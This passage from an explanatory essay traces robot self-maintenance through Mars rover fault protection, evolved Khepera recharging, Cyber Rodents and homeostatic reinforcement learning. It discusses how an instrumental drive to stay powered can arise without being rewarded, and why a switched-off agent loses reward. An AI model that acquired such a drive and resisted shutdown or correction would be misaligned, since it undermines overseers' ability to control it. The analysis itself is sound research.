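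A Mars rover's software treats a long loss of contact with Earth as a fault, so part of the rover's self-protection is restoring people's ability to command it. Mod I, by contrast, could circle its corridors without hearing from anyone.

Fault protection can still override people's earlier instructions. For example, the low-power response cancels radio sessions engineers have scheduled and replaces them with its own. But after a fault ends a set of activities, the spacecraft is not supposed to resume them until people tell it to. Under the 1995 guidelines, people can also change the thresholds that trigger a response, or disable the response.

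The designers could write automatic responses only for faults they had foreseen, which gave them a practical reason to return control to people. The guidelines do not usually require fault protection to handle errors in the spacecraft's own design. Because programmers wrote all these responses in advance, the rovers are not a test of theories about whether a learning agent would accept interruption.

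### Spirit fails to shut down

Spirit's first serious fault came from a design error. It began on January 21, 2004, the rover's 18th Martian day, or sol. Reeves, who led the work on the flight software, and Neilson, who led the work on fault protection, describe it in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

Spirit stored its data as files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Whenever the computer started, it built an index of these files in its working memory. The index kept space for deleted files, so deleting files did not make it smaller. A wrong setting let the index take as much of the shared memory as it needed. On sol 18 the memory ran out. This should only have made a file write fail, but a second wrong setting froze the program that was writing the file.

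A health monitor detected the frozen program and restarted the computer, as the designers intended. But each restart rebuilt the index, which filled the memory and froze the program again, so Spirit kept restarting. To give people time to intervene, the software waited 15 minutes before each of the first two restarts and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern.

The frozen program also prevented Spirit from turning itself off. Before a shutdown, the software had to stop the flash memory, which required a lock that the frozen program was holding. The software waited for the lock with no time limit, so Spirit stayed on through the night, when its panels produced no power, and its battery drained.

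On sol 20, the little telemetry the engineers had showed that Spirit was warmer and had less charge than they had predicted, so it had probably been awake all night. They sent a shutdown command, and the radio signal stopped when expected. Fifty minutes later they commanded a "beep", a short radio signal that Spirit could send only if it was still on. They received the beep, which meant that the shutdown had failed.

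The engineers then tried to cancel the next few radio sessions to save charge, but Earth had already set below the Martian horizon and the commands did not reach Spirit. Restarts had interrupted other commands partway through. The engineers also asked the teams running the Mars orbiters to turn off the beacons that would have prompted the rover to transmit.

Spirit's software had accepted the shutdown command and started to carry it out, but the rover stayed on because one program was waiting for another. This might look like resistance to an onlooker, but nothing in the rover favoured staying on, and doing so was draining its battery. Being able to shut down is part of how a solar-powered robot keeps itself charged through the night.

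The next night, the software detected the low battery and started its low-power response, which also failed to shut Spirit down. Then, sometime between 4:28 and 6:15 in the morning, a separate circuit called the battery charger board disconnected the batteries from the electronics. The board was there to keep the batteries from draining completely, and it worked without the flight software. Sunlight on the panels woke the rover at 8:57.

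From 8:30 that morning, the engineers repeatedly sent a command that would put Spirit into "crippled mode". In this mode, the computer starts without using its flash memory and instead uses a small, empty file store in working memory. Hardware in the rover carried out the command by setting bits that the software would read at its next start, so the frozen program could not block it. Shortly after 11:00, the engineers received a signal from Spirit and ordered a restart.

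At 12:20 they commanded a 24-hour shutdown. They later asked for two beeps and received neither, which this time meant that the shutdown had worked.

Spirit did not retain the crippled-mode setting when it lost power, so the engineers had to resend the command each sol. They deleted old files, tested the memory, and on sol 32 erased and rebuilt the whole file store. Science resumed the next sol. Reeves and Neilson write that without crippled mode, which came from an earlier Mars mission, the rovers' mission "may well have been lost".

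A software update in April 2004 limited how long the rover would wait for its flash memory. If a shutdown still could not finish, a hardware alarm clock would cut the power. The update also made the rover enter crippled mode automatically after several restarts, a repair that had previously needed people.

Curiosity, a larger rover that landed in 2012, had a similar problem about six months into its mission. lzip's *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly* explains that errors in flash memory caused several programs to hang, and the main computer could not turn off for its usual recharge. Engineers switched the rover to its second computer, as JPL's *Computer Swap on Curiosity Rover* (2013) reports.

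### Opportunity's deep sleep

Opportunity had a heater in its arm that would not turn off at night because a switch had failed. A thermostat turned the heater off during the day, but overnight it used about a third of the energy from the solar panels, which were producing less as winter approached and dust built up. By May 2004, the rover was active for only one or two hours on many days, according to JPL's *Mars Exploration Rover Mission Status* (2004).

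The April software update added a way around this called deep sleep, which cut power to the arm heater overnight. John Callas, who later managed both rovers, compared it to turning off a bedroom light with the master switch for the whole house (Lovett, *Energy and agony*). The refrigerator goes off too, but the food stays frozen if the power comes back in the morning.

On Opportunity, deep sleep also turned off a heater that protected an infrared spectrometer, which identified minerals from a distance. Tests on Earth suggested that one of its parts would be ruined at between −50 and −60°C. The engineers used models to predict that deep sleep would cool it to about −48°C, and they expected colder nights later in the winter.

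The engineers and scientists accepted the risk because deep sleep would add several hours of work a day. They tried it once on May 6, then waited until the spectrometer had finished its most important observations before using deep sleep regularly. Opportunity spent about 5,000 nights in deep sleep, by Callas's count. The team gave up some protection for one instrument so that the rest of the rover could do more, based on how much the scientists valued each kind of observation.

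People sometimes judged that they could protect a rover better than its automatic responses could. During a dust storm in November 2008, Spirit's panels produced only 89 watt-hours in a sol, the lowest output from either rover until then. In JPL's *Dust Storm Cuts Energy Supply of NASA Mars Rover Spirit*, Callas said that Spirit's best chance of survival was for people to keep control and avoid automatic fault protection. The controllers turned off selected heaters and told the rover not to communicate for several days. They could also consider a forecast that the storm might soon clear.

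Planners also chose where the rovers would spend the winter. They parked them on north-facing slopes, which tilted the solar panels towards the winter sun, low in the northern sky. Rayl (2016) quotes a member of Opportunity's team who complained that the rover lost energy because a climb tilted it away from the sun. RaccoonBot, by contrast, searches for a sunny position by itself.

### How the two missions ended

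Spirit got stuck in sand, so planners could no longer move it to a better slope. Its batteries drained, and it stopped communicating in 2010. JPL attributes the loss to the Martian cold.

Opportunity's last signal arrived on June 10, 2018, during a dust storm that eventually surrounded the planet. The rover's panels were producing about 22 watt-hours a sol, less than 4 per cent of normal, according to National Geographic. The engineers assumed that the low-power response had put the rover to sleep. In the Planetary Society's *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update Special Report*, Callas said he expected Opportunity to sleep until its batteries had recharged past a threshold, then try to contact Earth.

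The storm cleared, but Opportunity did not respond to more than 1,000 recovery commands. Its clock may have lost the time when the power failed. Callas told GeekWire that without a working clock the rover "wouldn't know when to deep-sleep", so the faulty arm heater could have stayed on at night and used up whatever charge the panels collected.

If this explanation is right, Opportunity failed because it could not turn something off at night, which is much the same reason Spirit nearly failed in 2004. The team began trying to reset the clock on February 2, 2019, according to Science News' *After 15 years on Mars, it's the end of the road*, but NASA ended the mission on February 13. Nobody can check the explanation, because the rover sent no data after June 2018.

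In safe mode, both rovers depended on sunlight to recharge and on people to repair the fault. Spirit had enough of both kinds of help in 2004, but in 2018 Opportunity may never have recharged enough to receive commands from the people trying to recover it.

### What the protection costs

A rover in safe mode does no science. Matijevic and Dewell (2006) report in *Anomaly Recovery and the Mars Exploration Rovers* that each rover spent about 30 of 700 sols recovering from anomalies, or less than 5 per cent. A memory fault kept Spirit from normal work for about 15 sols, which would be roughly half of its recovery time.

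Most stops were much shorter. *Opportunity Recovers from Brief Operational Anomaly* (2006) describes one in August 2006, when fault protection interrupted Opportunity while it was taking pictures and restarted its computer. The rover no longer had a reliable position for its main antenna and did not attempt its planned activities. The next sol, engineers sent instructions to find the antenna's position again.

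Safe mode can delay contact with people. After an earlier restart, Opportunity missed a radio session with an orbiter because safe mode had put it into deep sleep, according to Mars Daily's *Slight Hiccup For Opportunity Before Getting To Erebus Crater*. The rover also lost the following sol's work.

False alarms are another drawback. The 1995 guidelines require that, outside critical events, a response triggered by mistake must not endanger the spacecraft. They also call for two independent detections before the most severe responses if a faulty sensor could otherwise trigger them. An automatic response can also mislead the people who have to find the fault. During Spirit's memory fault, a restart erased the software's record of where the main antenna was pointing. The software then declared a radio fault and switched to a very slow rate for receiving commands, although the radio was working.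 The engineers spent a sol puzzling over the change.

Curiosity's software includes more than 1,000 fault monitors and 39 responses, according to *The Curiosity Mars Rover's Fault Protection Engine* (Benowitz, 2014). With so many monitors, even very rare false alarms add up. If each of 1,000 monitors had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on any sol, the rover would have one about every 100 sols.

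A real but minor fault can also stop work for days. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mystery solved* reports that Curiosity was out of full operation for more than a week in 2016, most likely because of a software mismatch in one way of transferring images. Engineers resumed work by avoiding that method. A narrower response might have saved some of that time, but the rover would have had to work out on its own that the fault was harmless.

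### Curiosity may end its day early

Curiosity gets its energy from decaying plutonium, so dust storms do not cut off its supply. But the generator produces only about 100 watts, and the rover needs batteries for activities that use more. *Dreaming on Mars* (Lee and Donaldson, 2013) reports that the rover spent about 70 per cent of its time asleep with its main computer off. As the plutonium decays, the batteries take longer to recharge, which leaves less energy for science.

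Engineers allow extra time in each day's plan in case an activity takes longer than expected. When everything went well, Curiosity used to stay awake for the leftover time. JPL's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA’s Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* (2025) reports that the rover can now go to sleep as soon as it finishes its tasks, so its battery needs less recharging before the next plan. Engineers also let Curiosity combine some tasks, such as driving while it sends data to an orbiter, so that it finishes sooner.

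JPL presents this as giving the rover more autonomy, though the new choice is small. Engineers still write the task list, and Curiosity can sleep early only after finishing it. A low battery does not trigger early sleep, so the rover cannot use it to skip work and save charge.

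## The Khepera experiment: returning to a charger without being rewarded for it

In the mid-1990s Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, gave a small robot a battery that ran down and a place to recharge it, and used artificial evolution to develop its controller. Engineers wrote the Mars rovers' protective responses in advance, but Floreano and Mondada wrote no rule for recharging and awarded no points for it. After ten days, the best robots drove around their arena and returned to the charger just before the battery was empty.

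In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada (1996) asked whether evolution can produce a complex behaviour that the fitness function doesn't describe. Their experiment also directly tests whether a self-maintenance drive can appear because staying in operation helps with something else.

### The robot and the lit corner

The robot, a Khepera, was 55 millimetres across and weighed 70 grams. It had two wheels and eight infrared sensors that could detect a wall within 4 or 5 centimetres. Its arena measured 40 by 45 centimetres. A tower of 15 small lamps in one corner was the only light in the room. The charging area was the black floor within about 8 centimetres of the tower, and it covered about 3 per cent of the arena.

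The battery was simulated in software. A full charge lasted 50 steps of about 0.38 seconds each, or roughly 20 seconds, and driving onto the black patch refilled it instantly. The Khepera's real battery lasts about 40 minutes and takes another 30 to recharge, so using it would have stretched the experiment to about six years. The robot instead drew power through a cable from a workstation, which also ran the controller, so running out of simulated charge ended the trial but didn't cut the robot's power.

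The controller was a neural network with 12 inputs: the eight infrared sensors, two light sensors on opposite sides of the robot, a floor sensor that detected black, and the battery level. These inputs fed five hidden units, which also received the hidden units' activity from the previous step, so the network's response could depend on what had happened earlier. Two output units set the wheel speeds. The genome listed the network's 102 connection strengths and thresholds, which stayed fixed during testing, so no individual robot learned during its life.

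A single Khepera ran all 100 genomes of each generation in turn, moving randomly for five seconds between them. The first generations took about 45 minutes each, and later ones took longer because the robot kept going for longer. People entered the room only to replace blown bulbs.

### Why recharging paid

At each step, the robot scored

Φ = V × (1 − i),

where V is the average speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active infrared sensor, both between 0 and 1. The robot thus scored for turning its wheels fast while staying away from walls. It scored nothing on the black patch, where the formula would have given almost zero anyway because the walls were so close. The workstation added up the points and divided the total by 150, the largest number of steps it allowed in one life.

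Floreano and Mondada noted that a robot could score reasonably well by spinning on the spot in the middle of the arena. But a robot that never touched the black patch stopped after 50 steps, so it could earn points for at most a third of a full 150-step life. Floreano and Keller point out that a robot had to recharge at least twice to keep moving for all 150 steps.

Suppose a robot earns 0.6 points per step away from the charger and no points for three steps each time it visits. If it never recharges, it scores 50 × 0.6 / 150 = 0.20. If it recharges twice, it scores 144 × 0.6 / 150 = 0.58, nearly three times as much. Selection therefore favoured recharging even though the formula had no term for the battery.

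This advantage depends on how the experimenters limited each robot's lifetime and added up its points. The table shows the same hypothetical robot under four scoring schemes.

| Scoring scheme | Never recharges | Recharges |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 150 steps, total divided by 150 (the actual experiment) | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Up to 50 steps, total divided by 50 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Up to 150 steps, total divided by the steps the robot lasted | 0.60 | 0.58 |
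| Up to 500 steps, total divided by 500 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

With a cap of 50 steps, a robot gains nothing by recharging and loses the time it spends on the visit. The same is true if the total score is divided by the number of steps the robot lasted, because lasting longer then earns it nothing extra. With a cap of 500 steps, a robot that recharges scores more than nine times as much as one that doesn't.

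Floreano and Mondada report no runs with these other schemes, but an earlier experiment provides a rough comparison. In *Evolution of neural control structures*, Mondada and Floreano used the same formula for a Khepera in a maze, before they had introduced the simulated battery. The robots evolved to drive in circles a little smaller than the widest open space. The maze also differed in shape from the later arena, but the result fits the arithmetic, since a robot that cannot run out of charge can earn its points by circling in one place.

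Without the cap, a robot that recharged reliably would never have stopped, and the workstation could not have tested the next genome. Setting the cap at 150 steps also limited the advantage of recharging to a factor of three.

Robots earned no score just for staying in operation, so one that parked on the black charging patch would have lasted all 150 steps and scored zero. Floreano and Mondada suggested a further experiment with no score, in which the robots that lasted longest would reproduce. In that experiment, parking on the patch would have been a perfect strategy.

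### What the best robot did

After about 150 generations, the best robots survived to the 150-step cap. Over the remaining 90 generations, the best robots spent less time on the charger. Floreano and Mondada stopped at generation 240 and studied the best robot in detail, using a laser device to track its position.

When this robot started on the black patch, it left at once. It crossed the arena in slightly curved lines at nearly full speed, turned right whenever it met a wall, and usually made three or four turns before heading for the charger. It returned when its battery was down to about 10 per cent, enough for five more steps, and stayed only long enough to turn round. *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, a later paper by Floreano, gives the remaining charge on arrival as about 2 per cent, enough for one step.

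The scoring favours such late returns. If the hypothetical robot recharges every 25 steps instead of every 50, it needs five visits instead of two, and its score drops from 0.58 to 0.54. A robot that returns too late loses only the points it could still have earned in that life. An energy constraint, by contrast, makes a robot keep a reserve whether or not this improves its work.

The clearest evidence that the battery affected the robot's route is a test in which only the battery reading changed. Floreano and Mondada placed the robot at four points equally far from the charger. With a full battery, it avoided the black patch from all four. With 12 per cent charge, enough for six steps at most, it drove straight to it. The photographs of Walter's Elsie entering its hutch don't show how it behaved from the same position at a different charge level.

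The robot missed the charger from a few starting positions, mostly by a few millimetres and never by more than 3 centimetres. It could reach the charger from those positions if it passed through them rather than starting there.

### One hidden unit, battery and place

Floreano and Mondada also recorded the activity of the five hidden units while the robot drove. One, labelled v_h4, was nearly always inactive until the battery became low. Its activity then rose steadily until the robot reached the charger. Two other units were active most of the time but became inactive near walls, so they probably handled driving straight and avoiding collisions.

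The researchers then looked for signs that the network represented the robot's location. They held the feedback between the hidden units at its average value, placed the robot at regularly spaced points, and took one reading at each. They did this with a full and a nearly empty battery, and with the robot facing towards and away from the light. The activity of v_h4 varied across the arena in an orderly pattern that depended on the direction the robot faced.

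Floreano and Mondada compared this unit to cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular place, but they stressed that the resemblance was only functional. They concluded that the robot relied on an internal representation of its arena.

The maps of v_h4's activity do not establish this. With the feedback held constant, a unit's activity depends only on what the sensors read at that moment. In a room with one lamp, the light readings change in an orderly way from place to place, so a unit connected to the light sensors could produce an orderly map even if the network stored nothing about the arena. When the researchers cut the feedback connections, the robot could not navigate properly, which is better evidence that the network used some kind of memory. But a memory of only the last turn or two might explain this result.

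The maps for a full battery and a low one were also very similar. The unit's relationship with battery level appeared only while the robot was driving freely.

### Changing the light and the charger

The robot depended on the light to find its charger. When Floreano and Mondada switched off the lamps, it still drove across the arena, though in more curved lines, and turned at the walls. But it spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle. They thought it was probably trying to find a light, and concluded that the robot normally starts heading for the charger when about a third of its charge is left.

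Floreano describes two other tests. In one, the black patch no longer recharged the robot's battery, and the robot moved around on the patch until the battery ran out. In the other, the light was moved to a different corner while the charger stayed where it was. The robot went to the light and circled there, more widely than it had on the disabled charger, until its battery was empty. So the robot was steering towards the light, and had reached the charger only because the two were in the same place.

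These tests do not show whether the robot would have tried somewhere else with more time. It arrived with one to five steps left, and at its top speed of 8 centimetres per second it covers about 3 centimetres in a step, so it could not have reached another corner.

Floreano then continued evolution with the light in each of the three other corners, starting from the robots of generation 240. The best robots were doing as well as before within about 20 generations, although the original behaviour had taken 240. They adapted fastest when the light was in the corner diagonally opposite the charger. Floreano suggests that only a few important connections had to change in this case, because it mirrored the original layout.

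This was a change in the population rather than in any one robot. Robots whose networks led them to the wrong corner still ran out of charge, while others that had done worse in the original arena happened to do better in the new one and left more offspring. Floreano attributes the quick recovery to the variety still present in the population. When the light went back to its original corner after 80 generations, the best robots could still find the charger, but the population's average did not improve over the next 30 generations, probably because there was less variety left.

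### When evolution did not produce recharging

Floreano and Mondada repeated the main experiment with different starting weights and got similar results in only 150 generations. When they put small round obstacles in the arena from the start, the robots did not evolve to reach the charger regularly. The researchers then added the obstacles only after the robots could find the charger. That run lasted almost 1,000 hours, about four times as long as the original, and even the best robots could reach the charger from only a few starting positions.

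Recharging would also have raised the score in the arena with obstacles, but selection can spread a behaviour only if some robots already show it often enough to earn more points. The original arena made this likely. A full charge could carry the robot about one and a half metres, two and a half times the arena's diagonal, so a robot that kept driving had a fair chance of crossing the lit corner by accident. The designers had also provided a battery gauge, a floor sensor and a light that marked the charger. The network did not have to use these aids, but their presence meant that it did not need a substitute.

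*Approches évolutionnaires pour la robotique modulaire et anticipatoire* (Godzik, 2005) describes a student project that met a similar difficulty. A simulated Khepera with a gripper had to pick up cylinders and drop them outside the arena. It could remove little more than one cylinder per charge and could recharge in any of the four corners. At best, a single network evolved for the whole task removed one cylinder and then ran out of energy without recharging. Godzik attributes this to the robot having to go very close to the walls to recharge, while most of the cylinders were in the open.

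Godzik and the students solved the problem by evolving two behaviours separately. One collected cylinders as if energy were unlimited. The other reached a charging corner within a time limit by driving to a wall and following it. A third network then switched between the two according to the battery level. The recharging behaviour in this version evolved under a score for reaching the charger, so it is not an example of a drive that arose without being rewarded.

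The third network also needed feedback between its units to switch at two different levels. Without feedback, it acted like a rule with a single threshold, and the robot moved back and forth at the edge of the charging corner. The team ran the resulting controller on a real Khepera, with a person pressing a key in place of the floor sensor.

In *Incremental Robot Shaping*, Urzelai, Floreano and Dorigo (1998) proposed dividing the work in a similar way. They programmed or trained separate behaviours, let evolution develop the connections between them, and tested the method on tasks that included recharging.

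Mondada and Floreano drew a more optimistic lesson from the original experiment. They thought that a score should describe only the useful work a robot does for its owner, and that evolution would produce whatever the robot needed for self-sufficiency. The obstacle runs and the cylinder robot are counterexamples, because in both cases the robots had a reason to recharge and this was not enough. Mondada and Floreano conceded that evolving useful behaviour on real robots took too long to be practical.

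### Similar scores, different habits

Two robots can keep themselves charged equally well using different information. Seth (1998), in *Noise and the pursuit of complexity*, repeated the Lausanne experiment in simulation, which was far faster. Some populations evolved with a lot of random variation, or noise, in the sensor readings, the robot's movements and the size of the arena, while others evolved with almost none. Both produced robots that returned to the charger repeatedly, scored equally well and took paths that looked much the same.

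Seth then examined six robots of each kind. The low-noise robots had evolved to drive straight and turn when they met a wall. In a predictable arena, this routine happened to bring them back over the charger at regular intervals, and they kept to it when Seth removed the charger or the light. The high-noise robots reacted as the real Khepera had, searching the corner where the charger had been and circling when there was no light.

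Signals for an empty battery or a nearby light also affected more of the hidden units in the high-noise robots. When Seth removed the walls from the simulation and made the charging area a full circle around the light, the high-noise robot reached it much more often than the low-noise robot, which almost never did. When he copied the networks onto a real Khepera, only those from the high-noise robots worked well.

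The low-noise robots stayed charged mainly because of the shape of the arena, but someone counting their returns to the charger could easily have concluded that they responded to a low battery. The test with full and low charge established that the Lausanne robot did respond to its battery. Its high score and long life alone would not have shown this.

Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003), in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, made the task harder. In their simulation, they moved the charger for each trial, made a full recharge take 100 steps instead of being instant, and gave the robot no floor sensor to detect the charging area. A full battery lasted 285 steps. The score rewarded forward speed outside the charging area. They counted only forward movement because, in an earlier obstacle-avoidance task, half the runs with one type of controller had produced robots that shuttled back and forth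 at full speed. The simulator allowed this because it left out inertia.

A robot that avoided walls until its battery ran out scored about 3,200. A score above 6,400 meant that the robot could have kept going indefinitely. Recharging could therefore double the score, whereas in the original experiment it could as much as triple it.

Godzik and colleagues compared four types of controller. Two controlled the robot directly, one by setting the wheel speeds and the other by choosing simple moves such as "forward" or "left". The other two were supervisors, which chose at each step between ready-made behaviours such as avoiding obstacles, following light or stopping. One supervisor's behaviours set wheel speeds, and the other's were made up of simple moves. The researchers evolved each type ten times and then tested the evolved controllers in changed conditions.

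| Controller | Average best score | In an arena three times as large | With a battery that drained twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, wheel speeds | 6,044 | Lost a few per cent | Never survived |
| Direct, simple moves | 5,902 | Lost about 10 per cent | Survived in half the trials |
| Supervisor, wheel-speed behaviours | 5,845 | Lost more than 20 per cent | Mostly failed to reach the charger |
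| Supervisor, simple-move behaviours | 6,442 | Lost about 12.5 per cent | Always recharged fully |

The best supervisors explored until their energy was dangerously low, went to the light, and stayed there until the battery was nearly full. Most of the direct controllers stayed close to the charger and entered it more or less at random. Their scores differed by only 6 to 8 per cent from those of the best supervisors.

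Robots that stayed near the charger did almost as well as before in a larger arena, but those that explored turned back too late. When the battery drained faster, brief visits to the charger were no longer enough, and only the robots that waited there did well. The training score was therefore a poor predictor of how a robot would recharge when its surroundings or battery changed.

None of the four could get to the charger when a new obstacle stood in the way. But unlike the real Kheperas, these simulated robots recharged almost as well as before if the obstacles were there throughout evolution. The difference might be due to the simulation, the sensors or the way evolution worked, since the experiments differed in all three.

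### A sub-goal or a habit

Floreano and Mondada describe finding the charger and returning to it in time as "sub-goals created by the agent itself". They argue this because the score did not include either one, and because the robot combined its battery level with information about its location. A constant attraction to light would not explain the behaviour, because the robot avoided the lit corner when its battery was full.

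However, a simple mechanism could explain much of this. A low battery reading could turn avoidance of the light into attraction, as Walter intended in Elsie. The Khepera's network was more complicated and also used feedback, but none of the tests required it to have a goal of staying charged.

Each robot received a fixed network, and selection over many generations made networks that led to recharging more common. No robot learned during its life that an empty battery lowered its score, so it is also misleading to say that the agent itself created the sub-goals.

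Ending each of the evolved robot's trials after 50 steps could help to separate the two readings. Recharging would no longer improve its score, so a robot that treated recharging as a means to a higher score would have a reason to stop, provided it could detect the new limit. The Khepera had no sensor for this and no estimate of its future score, so it would presumably still drive to the charger as its battery ran down.

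The evidence therefore fits a habit better than a sub-goal. The robot went towards a particular light when a particular input was low. The habit is still an instrumental drive in origin, because it spread through the population by raising a score for something else.

The habit would not necessarily be easy to remove. Individual robots failed when the light was moved, but within about 20 generations the population included robots that used the light in its new position. Selection kept favouring networks that found the charger as long as robots that lasted longer scored more points. To remove that advantage, the experimenters would have had to change the scoring, for example by dividing each robot's points by the number of steps it lasted.

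A trial ended when the robot ran out of charge or reached 150 steps. The robot could sense its charge through its battery input and avoid running out by driving to the black patch. At 150 steps, the workstation ended the trial whatever the robot was doing. Going past this cap would have earned more points if the workstation had kept counting, so in that sense the robots had as much to gain from avoiding the cap as from avoiding an empty battery. But no movement of the wheels could delay the cap, so no genome could do better than another at avoiding it. The robots therefore evolved to recharge but not to avoid the cap.

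## Rewarding a robot for its energy state: the Cyber Rodents and homeostatic learning

Kenji Doya, Eiji Uchibe and colleagues built the Cyber Rodents in Japan and rewarded them for capturing batteries. Each robot's controller learned from those rewards while it ran, whereas the Lausanne robots were not explicitly rewarded for recharging and did not learn during their lives.

### Robots that capture batteries and exchange genes

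A Cyber Rodent is a two-wheeled robot, 22 centimetres long, with a camera and an infrared port. It forages for battery packs on the floor and can "mate" by facing another robot and exchanging "genes" over the infrared link. Doya describes the robots as a way to study agents under "the constraints of self-preservation and self-reproduction". When a reporter visited the laboratory for the MIT Technology Review article *I Rodent*, one robot was sitting still while others foraged. Doya called it lazy because it spent no energy to get a reward.

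Evolution needs a large population, and the laboratory had few robots. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya proposed letting many virtual individuals take turns controlling each robot. In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) used this method with 20 individuals on each of four robots, for a population of 80. They ran 1,000 generations in an arena 2.5 metres square, with ten runs at each of seven battery densities, ranging from 4 to 16 batteries on the floor.

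All 70 runs took place in simulation, because evolving hundreds of generations on real robots would have taken too long. Elfwing and Doya report that in their earlier work, behaviours from the simulator performed about as well on the real machines.

Each individual controlled a robot for three turns totaling 288 seconds. Its energy fell at every step and rose when it captured a battery, and it died if the energy ran out. It had one module for foraging and another for mating, and each learned from scratch by reinforcement learning. Capturing a battery or mating successfully earned 1 point, and everything else earned nothing.

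The genome had 51 numbers. Five were the weights of a small network that chose between foraging and mating, using the robot's energy level and the distances to whatever it could see. Four set parameters of the learning algorithm. The other 42 determined extra rewards that helped the modules learn faster.

These extra rewards were based on changes in a "potential", a number assigned to each situation. Suppose the potential is 3 when a battery is a metre away and 5 when it is half a metre away. Ignoring discounting, the robot gains 2 points for approaching and loses 2 for backing off, so it cannot collect points by driving back and forth. Such rewards can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the long run.

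### Two levels of selection

When two robots mated, each one's chance of producing offspring rose in proportion to its energy level. Elfwing and Doya drew the next generation at random from these offspring, without writing a fitness function. Genes therefore spread if they made robots mate often, stay well charged, or both.

Unlike evolution, the learning algorithm rewarded a mating equally whether or not it produced offspring. It also gave the same reward for a battery whether the robot's charge was nearly empty or nearly full. These rewards alone would not have taught a robot to recharge before mating. Evolution could correct this through the five weights that determined when the robot foraged, since its energy level was one of the network's inputs.

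The designers supplied the reward for capturing batteries, so these experiments cannot show that such a reward would arise without them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) addressed that question by simulating a population of agents that were born and died. Each agent inherited its parent's reward function with random changes, then learned from it throughout its life. Agents that kept their energy up lived longer and had more children, and positive rewards for food evolved.

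This result lies between the Khepera experiment and a designer-written reward. A reward for food spreads through the population only because it leads to more offspring, so the drive is instrumental in origin. But each individual is rewarded for the food itself. If food stopped helping an agent reproduce, the agent would still learn to look for it, and only later generations could lose the drive.

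### Foragers and trackers

The Cyber Rodents in Elfwing and Doya's study evolved two responses to seeing both a battery and the tail-lamp of another robot that was facing away. "Foragers" always went for the battery. "Trackers" waited for the other robot to turn round, provided their own energy was above a certain level.

Of the 70 final populations, 33 were mostly foragers, 28 were mostly trackers, and 9 were mixed. Mixed populations produced the most offspring at four of the seven battery densities. Battery density had no detectable effect on which strategy evolved.

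Elfwing and Doya then varied the proportions of foragers and trackers in one mixed population, repeating each test 100 times. Foragers had slightly more energy when they mated, 81 per cent of the maximum compared with 77 for trackers. But in populations of a single type, foragers averaged about 16 offspring each and trackers about 20. Foragers did best when they were rare, because the trackers around them did the waiting. The mixture was stable at about 25 per cent foragers, or one in each group of four.

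In the population that Elfwing and Doya analysed, the trackers spent about a fifth of their lives waiting for partners and still kept themselves well charged. Selection for survival and reproduction therefore did not simply favour the robots that spent the most time on their energy supply.

Rewarding robots for energy did not guarantee that all of them learned to get it. Even late in evolution, a few captured no batteries, usually because they got stuck in a corner and did not learn to leave it before their time ran out.

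### Reward as a fall in drive

A Cyber Rodent earned 1 point for each battery, no matter how much energy it already had. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) make the reward depend on need. They developed the idea as a theory of how animals learn, but it can also be used to train robots.

"Drive" in their theory is a number, the distance of the agent's internal state from its set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls:

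r = D(before) − D(after).

If a robot's set point is 100 units of charge and its drive D is the squared distance from that point, then D = (100 − h)², where h is the charge. The table compares a reward based on this drive with one that gives 1 point for each unit of charge gained.

| Change in charge | Drive before | Drive after | Homeostatic reward | Reward per unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
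| 40 to 60 | 3,600 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 60 to 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | 20 |
| 90 to 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 to 120 | 0 | 400 | −400 | 20 |

The same 20 units are worth less and less as the robot approaches its set point, and beyond it they count against the robot.

A small gain in charge is worth about twice the deficit multiplied by the gain. At a charge of 40, for instance, where the deficit is 60, one more unit earns 119 points, close to 2 × 60. The cue times deficit rule uses the same product, but it only selects an agent's next action, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's reward lets an agent learn a whole sequence of actions that ends at the charger.

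For several quantities at once, the general formula is

D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, h*ᵢ is its set point, and n and m determine the shape of the drive. The charging example has one quantity, with n = 2 and m = 1. To match observations of animals, Keramati and Gutkin choose n larger than m and m larger than 1, which makes an urgent need reduce the value of meeting a different one.

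Suppose n = 4, m = 2, and a robot has to regulate both its charge and its temperature. Cutting its charge deficit from 20 to 10 earns it 300 points if its temperature is on target, but only about 46 if its temperature is 40 units off. A reward like this might have discouraged Mod II from staying on its outlet while its circuits overheated, although Mod II could not learn.

### Why future rewards have to count for less

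Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent maximising these rewards also minimises its deviations from the set point, but only if it discounts future rewards. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

Suppose a robot loses 8,100 points by letting its charge fall from 100 to 10, then gains 8,100 by refilling ten steps later. Without discounting, the two cancel out, and the robot does as well as one that stayed near 100 throughout. With γ = 0.9, the gain from refilling is only about 2,800 points when discounted back to the time of the fall, so the robot is about 5,300 points worse off.

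In general, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ) × S,

where D₀ is the drive at the start and S is the discounted sum of all later drives. A robot can increase this total only by reducing S. The total can never exceed D₀, so a robot that starts at 40 can earn at most 3,600 points in its life, however long it runs.

Under this formula, if no rewards follow once a robot stops, its total is the same as if the drive had stayed at its last value for ever. Running flat is therefore as bad as sitting at zero charge indefinitely, and the designer need not add a separate penalty for it. But a robot that someone switches off at a charge of exactly 100 loses nothing, because the most it could still have earned is zero. At a charge of 40, it would lose the chance to earn up to 3,600 points.

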